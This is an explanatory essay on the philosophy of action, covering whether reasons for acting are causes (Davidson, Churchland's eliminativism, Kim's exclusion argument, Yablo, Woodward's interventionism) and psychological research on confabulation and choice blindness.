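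This answer works only if good interpretations agree about which event was which. Suppose Brown says that Amelie went to Chicago to see Carol, Jones says that she went to see Steve, and their interpretations are equally good. Then nothing settles which wish caused the trip, and Davidson loses the fact he challenged non-causalists to explain. He can't break the tie by appealing to her brain, because he denies that strict laws connect brain events with wishes and relies on interpretation to determine which brain event was which wish. So his causalism needs something like his comparison with temperature to be right, at least about people's reasons.

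In his dissertation, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), Child noted that philosophers had often thought interpretivism and a causal view of the mind conflict, or belong to separate perspectives on behaviour. In *Causality, interpretation, and the mind* (1994), he argues that there is no tension between them, because we can understand the mind causally without treating beliefs and desires as internal entities that act on one another.

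A recession can explain why a shop closed, even though a recession consists partly of shops closing, because it involves much more than one shop and the shop would probably have survived in better times. Similarly, the woman's desire for air could explain why she opened the window if it also shows in other behaviour, such as complaining about the heat or going out onto the balcony when the window sticks. If opening the window is all there is to that desire, an interpreter who says she wanted air has only redescribed what she did.

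## The case that attributions only describe, and the replies

If the only sign of the woman's desire for air is that she opened the window, saying she wanted air doesn't tell us why she opened it. Some philosophers suspect all explanations by beliefs and desires are empty in this way. Others think beliefs and desires belong to a false theory that brain science will replace, or that causes in the brain are enough to produce behaviour without them.

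### Opium and the dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to make people sleep, and they applaud. The joke is that his answer only restates what he was asked to explain. Suppose we see a man take an umbrella and conclude that he expects rain. If we then say that he took it because he expects rain, we seem to have done what the candidate did, since our only evidence for the belief is the act we are using it to explain.

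Explanations that cite beliefs and desires are in one way worse than the opium explanation, because we can adjust both the belief and the desire to fit the action. If the man takes the umbrella, we can say he expects rain and wants to stay dry. If he leaves it, we can say he expects sunshine, or that he expects rain and likes getting wet. Some pair will fit whatever he does, and an explanation that would have fitted any outcome doesn't show why this one occurred. Hempel and Oppenheim had this worry about motives that people supply after the event.

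Gilbert Ryle's account of motives can seem to concede that attributing a motive only describes behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he denied that a motive is an inner event that precedes and causes an action. He thought that explaining a boast by vanity is like explaining why a pane broke by saying that it was brittle. On this view, a vain man need not feel a pang of vanity before he boasts. But if vanity is just a tendency to do things like boasting, this explanation may seem as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

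Ryle answers that vanity shows itself in many ways. A vain man also fishes for compliments, changes the subject when someone praises a rival, and daydreams about his own triumphs. Ryle compares a statement about a disposition to a season ticket, because it entitles us to make certain inferences. If we know that a man is vain and that someone important has just come in, we can expect him to show off, even if we have never seen him do it in company like this.

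Beliefs work in the same way. If the man with the umbrella expects rain, he will probably also bring in the washing, turn down a bet on a dry afternoon and have doubts about the barbecue. Each response combines the same belief with a different desire. If he instead expects sunshine and is only returning the umbrella to a neighbour, he will probably leave the washing out, so what he does with the washing is evidence about why he took the umbrella. If he brings it in, we could still say that he expects sunshine and wants his shirts to stay wet, but we would need another odd desire to explain the bet and another for the barbecue.

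Even the candidate doctor's answer has some content. It implies that the patient didn't fall asleep because he had been up all night, because of the wine he took with the opium, or because he expected the drug to work, so a chemist who wants to know more should examine the opium. "Dormitive virtue" may well name the right cause without explaining how it works, like "the cause of the flood" in Davidson's reply to the logical-connection argument. Similarly, "He took it because he expected rain" rules out that he took the umbrella out of habit or to use as a walking stick. Someone who asks about another person's reasons often wants to know no more than that.

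### Beliefs as parts of a failed theory

On this defence, beliefs resemble electrons or magnetic fields. We infer them from some observations, use them to predict others, and judge them by how well those predictions turn out. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, accepts the comparison and points out that scientists have often had to stop believing in things they had inferred this way.

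Churchland calls our everyday understanding of mental states such as beliefs and desires "folk psychology", and argues that it is an empirical theory with laws. One law is roughly that people who want something, and believe they can get it by doing a certain thing, will do that thing if they are able to, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way of getting it. He thinks these laws have the same structure as those of physics, except that they rely on relations between propositions, as in the law that someone who fears something wants it not to happen, where physics relies on relations between numbers, as in the law that a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. He also thinks we understand "fear", like "force", by knowing the laws it appears in.

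Churchland expects a completed neuroscience to show that beliefs and desires do not exist, a view he calls eliminative materialism. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, describes one of his historical precedents. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, whose movement explained warming, cooling and melting. When physicists worked out that heat is the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric did not exist.

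Eliminative materialism is more radical than the claim that attributions only describe, because it implies that "he expects rain" doesn't even describe the man correctly. Churchland presents it as a serious possibility, not an established result. But he thinks the facts already show that folk psychology is at best "a partial and unpenetrating gloss" on a more complex reality. This weaker conclusion is close to saying that folk psychology describes without explaining.

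Churchland grants that ordinary people have remarkable success in explaining and predicting one another with folk psychology, but he argues that we overlook its failures. It is almost no help in understanding mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder runs to the right spot to catch a ball. It treats learning as storing and handling beliefs, but infants have to learn how to do that, so it can't explain how learning begins. It also hasn't progressed. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy but had to stop, and Churchland says we explain even human beings hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, he argues, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are merging into a single account of our species that has no place for beliefs and desires.

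Much of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody ever used the fielder's beliefs to explain how his legs carry him to the ball, and a theory of the tides isn't false just because it leaves earthquakes unexplained. Lack of progress doesn't by itself make a generalization suspect, since people have known for just as long that unsupported things fall. The point about learning is stronger, because it shows that having beliefs depends on abilities we can't explain by citing further beliefs, but it doesn't show that there are no beliefs.

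Folk psychology's predictive success is a bigger problem for Churchland than he allows. He suggests that it may come from "selective application and forced interpretation", as when an astrologer's clients remember the predictions that came true. But suppose a woman in Lisbon writes to a stranger in Oslo, offering to sell him a violin if he meets her at a railway station in Paris at noon on 3 June, and both turn up. We can predict this from what the letter says and what each of them wants, and there is nothing to reinterpret afterwards. The example shows that what people do depends on what they have read in a way that follows the meaning of the words, and any theory that replaces folk psychology will have to account for this. It doesn't prove that beliefs exist, because sailors navigated well with an astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

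Functionalists offer a different defence. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Creatures with very different insides could therefore share the same belief, just as clocks with different mechanisms can all keep time. On this view, discoveries about the human brain wouldn't show that there are no beliefs.

Churchland replies with a story about alchemy. Alchemists held that metals are shiny and melt because a spirit called mercury inhabits them. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist might have said that "ensouled by mercury" just means disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated, and so on. No discovery about atoms could then have refuted him, but his theory would have been as bad as before. Like the dormitive virtue, the example shows that we can't defend a state just by defining it through its effects.

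But Churchland himself says that the alchemists owed what control they had over metals more to the craft they learned as apprentices than to their theory. Nobody is trained that way to make predictions from letters about violins. We predict the meeting in Paris by working out what two people will do, given what they want and what they have read, so our success depends on the theory in a way the alchemists' success mostly didn't.

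Another defence is that folk psychology sets out what it is rational to do, and so can't be false in the way that a theory of heat can. Churchland accepts that people who believe one thing, and believe that it implies another, will usually come to believe the other, and that this law relies on logic. But he points out that the gas laws rely on arithmetic, and nobody thinks they prescribe how gases ought to behave. We also don't admire everything that folk psychology predicts people will do. For example, someone who wants something with all her heart and learns that she can't have it will usually be shattered. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole of folk psychology is a set of norms. It is less effective against William Dray, who claimed only that historians use norms to explain actions, and who could accept that people are also predictable in other ways.

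Churchland's 1981 paper assumes without defending it that folk psychology is a theory of causes, and Campbell attacks this premise. Caloric and molecular motion competed because both were supposed to cause the same things, but Campbell argues that giving a reason is not causal explanation at all, so a better causal theory can't replace it. Following the philosopher Mark Thornton, he thinks we take a different point of view in each case. When we give someone's reasons, we follow their reasoning as they would in the first person, whereas when we give causes, we cite properties that anyone could observe.

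This reply helps non-causalists somewhat, because if they don't think of the man's belief about the weather as an object in his brain, they needn't worry that nobody has found it there. But "he took the umbrella because he expected rain" can still be false. If experiments showed that what people think about the weather never affects whether they take umbrellas, it would be strange to keep insisting that he took his because he expected rain.

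### Whether the brain leaves anything for beliefs to do

Even if neuroscientists never give up the word "belief", they may one day trace every step from the man's brain to his hand on the umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it is widely thought that beliefs and desires couldn't explain what we do if they had no causal influence on our behaviour. We would be little more than spectators of our own bodies, and it would be hard to see why anyone should thank or blame us for what our bodies did.

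In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo introduces the problem with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. At dawn a twelve-year-old boy, Douglas, stands at the top of his grandparents' house and pretends to conduct the town. He points and windows light up, he gives orders and the courthouse clock booms, and finally he tells the sun to rise. All of it happens when he commands it, but his commands don't cause it. The clock's wheels, for example, had already determined that it would strike.

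Here we rely on the exclusion principle, according to which something is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from it already guarantee that outcome. The principle causes trouble when we apply it to Douglas's own finger. Events in his nerves and muscles guarantee that the finger will move, so if his decision to point is distinct from those events, it seems to have as little effect on his finger as on the sun.

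Jaegwon Kim made this into the best-known argument against philosophers who think that the mind depends on the brain but that mental properties are not physical properties. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is sufficient for it.
2. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
3. Our movements don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes, like a man hit by two fatal bullets at the same moment.
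4. So mental properties don't cause our movements.

Kim thought the conclusion that beliefs cause nothing was unacceptable, and took this as a reason to give up the second premise and identify beliefs with physical states.

Davidson seems to avoid having to choose between two causes, because on his view the woman's noticing the stuffy air was itself an event in her brain. But his critics asked which of that event's properties mattered to its effects. When a heavy red brick breaks a window, it does so because of its weight, not its colour. Ted Honderich argued that Davidson's view makes mental properties as irrelevant as the colour. Davidson held that causes fall under strict laws and that these laws involve only physical properties. Honderich concluded that mental events have their effects by virtue of their physical properties alone. That an event in the woman's brain was a desire for air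 would then have nothing to do with her getting up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* raises a doubt about Honderich's inference. A person can talk only if she was born, but she doesn't talk by virtue of having been born. Likewise, an event may need physical properties to cause anything, yet those may not be the only properties that explain what it causes.

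Davidson gave his own answer in "Thinking Causes" (1993). He doubted that "by virtue of" makes sense here, because on his view one event causes another however we describe them, and descriptions matter only when we explain something. He added that mental properties do make a difference, because two events with the same physical properties must have the same mental properties. If the event in the woman's brain had not been a desire for air, it would also have been physically different, and might have had different effects.

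That last step is not yet justified. In a brickyard where bricks of the same weight always have the same colour, a brick of a different colour would also have a different weight. If the brick had been a different colour, the window might therefore have survived, even though the colour did nothing to break it. Davidson can repeat that causes differ from explanations, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* treats as crucial to his view. "The red thing" and "the heavy thing" pick out the same cause, but only "heavy" explains the damage. We would still need to know whether "she wanted air" explains her action, as "heavy" explains the damage, or only picks out its cause, as "red" does.

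Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, argues that Davidson's reply is consistent with the rest of his view on only one reading, and that on this reading Davidson can't explain how reasons are connected with actions. Marcelo Fischborn, however, notes that philosophers increasingly think Davidson's theory was wrongly accused of giving the mind no causal role, although most have abandoned the theory for various reasons.

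### A cracked flask and a pecking pigeon

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted that only the physical details cause behaviour, but argued that beliefs can still explain it. Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Certain molecules break the glass by hitting a certain spot. The water's temperature is not one of those impacts, but it ensures that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough to break it. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program ensures that electrical events of the right kind happen without itself being one of them. The man's expectation of rain may similarly ensure that he is in one of the brain states that will send his hand to the umbrella.

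Kim replied that a property which only "programs" for an effect has no effects of its own, and can at most give us information about the real causes underneath. *Causal Explanation* argues that he was mistaken about Jackson and Pettit's proposal. But even if Kim were right, that would do little to show that attributions don't explain behaviour. Someone who mentions the temperature to explain why the glass cracked tells us that other molecules would have broken it if the ones that hit it had missed. We couldn't learn that from a list of the molecules that hit it, so she has done more than redescribe the crack.

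Yablo doesn't accept that only the physical details cause behaviour. His best-known example, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells, is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Her peck depended on the target being red rather than on its being scarlet, because she would have pecked at a crimson target too. But if redness and scarletness were competing causes, the exclusion principle would make the redness irrelevant, since the target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck.

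Yablo concludes that mental states and brain states are not rival causes. Being red is part of being scarlet, in the sense that it is what remains when we leave out the exact shade. In the same sense, Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, and nobody thinks that the guzzling prevented the drinking from being a cause of his death. Yablo suggests that mental states are parts of brain states in this way. If so, the two are not distinct in the way the exclusion principle requires.

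He adds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect required and nothing more. To make this precise, he says that one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. The target's redness screens off its scarletness, since Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red. Its being coloured doesn't screen off its redness, since she would have ignored a green target. So redness is the proportional cause.

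The comparison with colours may not hold. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that different shades of one colour exclude each other, whereas different physical bases of one mental state need not. A surface can't be scarlet and crimson all over, but perhaps a brain could be in two physical states at once, either of which would amount to expecting rain. The objection weakens Yablo's claim about what mental states are more than it weakens the point about proportionality, since we can ask whether the effect would still have occurred if the physical details had been different without settling how those details relate to the mental state.

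Yablo also considers whether what a belief or desire is *about* matters to behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Someone there who was just like you on the inside would want that liquid, not water, yet would reach for the glass exactly as you do. So it can seem irrelevant to your behaviour that your desire is for water. Yablo replies that being about the same thing can still be what unites many different inner states. For example, he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are too many ways of thinking of oneself as in Paris for any inner description to cover them all, so we have to mention Paris to say what the anxious occasions have in common.

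### Changing a belief to see what else changes

On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, or change how likely it is. The account doesn't require pushing or strict laws. This is the dependence test, with the added rule that, for the test to be fair, the intervention must affect the second thing only through the first. For example, if we change what the man expects by showing him a new forecast, there mustn't be an advertisement for umbrellas beside it, because the advertisement could also affect what he does.

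Suppose that three brain states, A, B and C, would each amount to the man's expecting rain, and that he doesn't expect it in any other state.

| Brain state | Does he expect rain? | Chance that he takes the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.95 |
| C | Yes | 0.95 |
| Any other | No | 0.05 |

One morning he is in brain state A. Changing his mind about the rain would lower the chance that he takes the umbrella from 0.95 to 0.05, but moving him to brain state B without changing that belief would leave the chance at 0.95.

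The effect of removing state A depends on what would replace it. If B or C would replace it in a proportion *q* of cases, the chance that he takes the umbrella is 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), or 0.05 + 0.90*q*. That is 0.05 if neither ever would, 0.50 if one of them would half the time, and 0.95 if one of them always would. So we can't tell from "he took it because he was in state A" whether he would have taken it otherwise, but we can from "he took it because he expected rain".

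The example shows that an action can depend on a belief even though the brain state on each occasion is enough to make the action very likely. On Woodward's account, that dependence makes the belief a cause. *Exclusion Excluded* argues that the best version of the account implies that the exclusion principle is false, though with a drawback. It also argues that earlier discussions neglected how mental and physical properties are related.

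A defender of exclusion can use that relation to object that we never changed the belief on its own, because whenever the chance fell to 0.05 we had also moved the man out of states A, B and C. When a car hits a wall, its shadow on the wall moves with it, so a change in the shadow usually goes with a change in the damage. We can show that the shadow does no damage by moving the street lamp, which changes the shadow but not the car. But we can't take away the man's belief while leaving him in state A, so we can't do the equivalent experiment to find out whether the belief, like the shadow, has no effect.

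Woodward replies that the experiment makes no sense and that it is a mistake to demand it. We can't keep a target scarlet and stop it being red either, yet nobody concludes that Sophie didn't peck because it was red. His reply seems right if a cause is something that, when changed, changes the effect. Someone who thinks that a cause has to produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another, will say that A produced the movement and that the belief is our way of grouping A with B and C. The table can't settle which idea of a cause is right. It also supports the defender in another way, because once we know that the man is in state A, learning that he expects rain doesn't improve our prediction.

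Kim could go further and say that expecting rain is the same thing as being in A, B or C. The belief would then cause the action because it is a physical state, and this would not support the view that attributions only describe.

If the chance were instead 0.95 in state A but only 0.60 in state B, it would matter which state the man was in, and his belief would be only part of the explanation. Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed a stricter version of the idea, on which A wouldn't be a cause at all if the man would have taken the umbrella without it. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) finds two problems with their version and proposes one closer to Yablo's, which still allows sciences such as psychology to have causes of their own. We would have to find out whether the effects of people's beliefs depend as little on the details of their brains as they do in the table.

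### How to tell an explanation from a redescription

The candidate doctor had no evidence for the dormitive virtue except that opium makes people sleep. An attribution does better when there is independent evidence for it, such as the man's remark at breakfast that it looked like rain. Non-causalists can readily accept this. When Wittgenstein asked why his student had pushed him into the river, he looked for such evidence in what the student said and in the student's earlier behaviour.

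An attribution should also lead to new predictions, such as that the man will refuse a ticket for an open-air play that evening. Interpretivists base their whole account on such predictions. A follower of Dray will give them less weight, because Dray holds that a principle of action can survive many cases in which people fail to follow it. But a follower who never counts a failed prediction against an attribution is in no better position than the candidate doctor.

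The dependence test is more awkward for non-causalists. They use it themselves, as when D'Oro asks whether she would have gone to the conference if it had been in Sheffield. But if they also accept Woodward's account of causation, any reason that passes the test is a cause. They therefore have to say that causation is more than dependence, perhaps that it requires a physical process that moves the body. This view of causation is similar to that of Kim, whose argument threatens to leave beliefs with no causal role.

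A stray comma can change a language model's output without being a reason for it, so passing the test isn't enough to make something a reason. Failing the test doesn't rule something out as a reason either. Carol could be the reason Amelie went to Chicago, even if Amelie might have gone to see Steve had Carol been away. To find out, we need to look at how the trip came about, for example whose news made her book the ticket.

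A good explanation also shows why one thing happened rather than another. The man's expectation of rain explains why he took the umbrella rather than leaving it at home, but not why he took it rather than a raincoat. The dormitive virtue may explain why the opium rather than the wine put the patient to sleep, but not why opium brings sleep rather than a fever. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* proposes using such contrasts to answer the exclusion problem. State A might explain why the man's fingers closed on the handle in one way rather than another, while his belief explains why he picked up the umbrella rather than walking past it. The two explanations then don't compete, because they answer different questions.

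Non-causalists can accept this too, since Dray's "thing to do" is always the thing to do rather than something else. But the contrast they need is sometimes between two reasons for the same act. Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, imagines that Mary and Jane both refuse to answer a question. They both think it is stupid and that stupid questions should go unanswered. Mary keeps quiet because the question is stupid, whereas Jane keeps quiet because Jack is there, and she never joins in a discussion when he is. Hornsby thinks Mary's reason made a difference to what she did, and that this makes the explanation causal, even though there may be no event of her not answering that anything could cause. Non-causalists may dislike the word "causal", but they will probably have to ask what each woman would have done if the question had been a good one before they can say that Mary was silent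 because of the question and Jane because of Jack.

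## What people's accounts of their own reasons are worth

To find out whether Mary kept quiet because she thought the question was stupid, most people would ask her, and they would usually take her word for it. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special weight we give to what someone says about her own mind. But psychologists have found that people sometimes confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a false account of why they did something. Mary could be right that she thought the question was stupid and wrong that this kept her quiet. So we need to know whether her authority covers only what she thinks, or also which of her thoughts made her act.

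### Where the authority comes from

Wittgenstein noticed that a court expects people to know why they acted, but not to know the laws that govern their bodies and minds. Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, reconstructs the argument Wittgenstein built on this. As Davidson's critics also pointed out, someone can give her own reason without the observations we normally need to identify a cause. She is usually certain of it too. Wittgenstein thought it was a confusion to conclude from this that her reason is a cause she sees from the inside.

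Queloz thinks that when Wittgenstein distinguished reasons from causes, he was making a point about how we use the word "reason". What someone sincerely gives as her reason is what we call her reason, so giving it is the normal criterion of having it. On this view she is avowing her reason, not reporting something she has found inside herself. Wittgenstein's argument would be a bad one if it were only that people are certain of their reasons and can only guess at causes, because that difference doesn't show that reasons are not causes. A woman may be certain who her father is and have no idea who the masked man at a party is, even if the masked man is her father.

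Wittgenstein imagined a man who always guesses correctly what other people are thinking. To check his guesses, we would have to ask those people. It seems that the makers of a brain scanner that detected reasons would likewise have to begin by showing that its results matched what truthful people said. But once the scanner had proved reliable in clear cases, we could use it to correct people's accounts of their reasons. People presumably first judged thermometers by whether they matched what felt hot and cold, and we now trust a thermometer over someone with a fever who says the room is freezing.

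Wittgenstein allowed for exceptions to taking people's word about their own reasons, such as when they are insincere or deceive themselves. Queloz argues that we can recognise these exceptions only because we normally take people's word. Still, we need evidence other than a person's word to decide that she is deceiving herself about her reason.

The philosopher Severin Schroeder points out that we know some causes immediately too. Someone who jumps because she saw a light doesn't need an experiment to find out what startled her. Queloz answers that such cases are too rare, because a causalist needs people to know the cause immediately whenever they immediately know their reason. But a causalist who agrees with Davidson that people can be wrong about which motive moved them doesn't need this to hold in every case.

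In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe asked how we know what we are doing. A woman working a pump doesn't have to watch her arm to find out that she is pumping water. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. His knowledge of what he is doing is more like the list than the record.

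Anscombe's account also covers a person's aims. Amelie can say without observing herself that she is going to Chicago to see Carol, because seeing Carol is part of what she is doing. We can test what she says against what she does next. If she goes straight to Steve's house and never rings Carol, she has either changed her mind or misled us. But knowing her aim doesn't tell her how she came to have it. She might never have thought of visiting Carol if she hadn't been missing Steve.

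Davidson offered a different explanation in "First Person Authority" (1984). Suppose Amelie says, "I believe that Wagner died happy," and she and her listener both know that she holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" true. To know what she believes, they also have to know what she means by that sentence. Her listener has to interpret her words and may get them wrong, but she can't usually be wrong about what she means, because her words get their meaning from how she regularly uses them. This gives her an advantage over her listener in knowing what she believes, but not in knowing which belief led her to act. She could know what she means by "I went because of Carol" and the sentence could still be false.

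Richard Moran points out in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that someone who is asked whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not into her mind. She tells you what she believes by making up her mind about the weather. Moran contrasts her with a patient in psychoanalysis who concludes from her analyst's evidence that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. The patient may be right, but she knows about her anger only from evidence, as the analyst does. This is a little like learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, few people would call introspection.

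Moran's account works well for someone who is still deciding. If Amelie is wondering whether to go to Chicago, she can decide what her reason for going would be by deciding what makes the trip worth taking. The account works less well once the person has acted. If we ask the woman at the window why she opened it, she may consider the room, notice that it is stuffy, and say so. She believes the room is stuffy, and that is a good reason to open a window, but it may not be why she opened it.

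### Stockings, detergents and a job application

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgments. In their best-known study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly all said no when asked whether it could have affected them.

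In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to name Tide when the experimenters asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide", even though they could still remember the pairs.

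People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and the scene affected them just as much. But 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have affected them. If so, someone who wasn't there should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows by asking women to read a long job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants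 then said how much each had influenced their judgments. Other people, the observers, never saw the application and only guessed how such facts would affect them. A correlation of 1 in the table means perfect agreement, and 0 means none:

| Judgment about the applicant | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
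| How much they like her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, since everyone knows that good credentials make a person seem clever. On the other judgments, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be repeating what usually makes parties enjoyable. The only private information he uses may be a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there.

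They concluded that we should credit people with awareness of an influence only when their reports are more accurate than an observer's guesses. This is a sensible rule for deciding when a report is evidence of insight, but failing the test doesn't show that a person lacks insight. A participant might have noticed that the credentials impressed her, while an observer simply guessed the same answer.

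### How often people were really wrong

Some of these errors are less certain than they look. If learning a word pair raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been a complete explanation. Others may have given the answer only because of the word pair and their mother's habits together. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants who cited some other influence may often have been right that it mattered more. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

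Another problem with the job application study is that it measured real effects by comparing group averages. If the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, the average effect could be zero, and participants who correctly reported how it affected them would count as mistaken. Each correlation also rests on only five points, one for each thing the researchers varied. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

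Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position affected them. People look at the stockings one pair at a time, usually from left to right. A shopper who compares each pair with the best so far, and prefers the newer one unless it is worse, will end up with the last pair. She is judging quality throughout, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she looks. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that the habit of shopping around might explain the result.

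This defends what the shopper denied, but not what she said in favour of her stockings. If she said they were sheerer than the others, she was wrong about the stockings, but she may still have been right about her reason, just as a woman with a fever may open a window because she wrongly thinks the room is stuffy. If looking at a pair last made it seem sheerer, and she chose it because it seemed sheerer, she failed to report only why it seemed that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. But if she first thought of sheerness when the interviewer asked, she was confabulating. We can't tell from the study which happened.

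K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980), tried to say when people's reports of their own thinking are reliable. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say the intermediate results aloud as she reaches them, and her reports will usually be a good guide to how she is working. She can also do this fairly well immediately afterwards. But if an experimenter asks about something she never paid attention to, or asks *why* she did something, she may have to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson asked many questions of this kind.

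Nisbett and Wilson didn't claim that people are always wrong. They wrote that their studies asked people questions seconds or minutes after the event, and that someone a researcher had trained or interrupted at the right moment might do better. They also accepted that people know more than observers do about their own plans and intentions. This matters because a reason for acting is often part of a plan. Amelie may have been thinking about seeing Carol for weeks, whereas the shoppers chose quickly between identical stockings they had no particular reason to care about. So we should trust Amelie more about what she went to Chicago to do than the shoppers about why they chose a pair of stockings.

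### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but usually not that any particular person's was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting swaps that people mentioned in an interview afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

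Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. That can't have been why they chose the original face. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real choices.

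This similarity shows that we can't pick out the true explanations by how confident or detailed they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which people normally confabulate and truthful reports are the ones that need defending. That doesn't follow, because false explanations can sound like true ones even if most explanations are true.

The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

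The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described a more extreme case in the 1970s. Surgeons had treated a patient's epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of his brain. Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere, which controlled the patient's speech and right hand, and a snowy scene to the right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. Asked to pick matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of a person's behaviour from whatever information it has.

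The patient's answer shows how readily someone can explain an action without knowing what prompted it. It doesn't show how often other people do this, because the surgeons had cut the connection through which he would normally have learned about the snow.

The choice blindness experiments have a different weakness, because people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 participants, who chose between pictures on a computer that sometimes showed them the wrong one. With colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs they had seen. They identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs.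 Their pupils had also widened when they saw the wrong picture, even if they didn't mention it.

The results for black-and-white faces were less clear. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. But they also identified only about half of the swaps they had mentioned, so they may have noticed some of the unmentioned ones and then forgotten them. Their pupils widened here too, though pupils might respond to something unexpected without the person being aware of it.

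Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew it wasn't the one they had chosen, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because people who confabulate are sincere.

Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to the card trick, although they think people there might be reluctant to accuse the experimenter. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Johansson had already said that interviews with participants confirmed they weren't just afraid to mention that something odd was going on. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also cites earlier work in which many people missed the swaps even after researchers accounted for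 attention, engagement and social pressure. So some people probably do miss the swaps, but a particular person's silence is poor evidence that they missed one.

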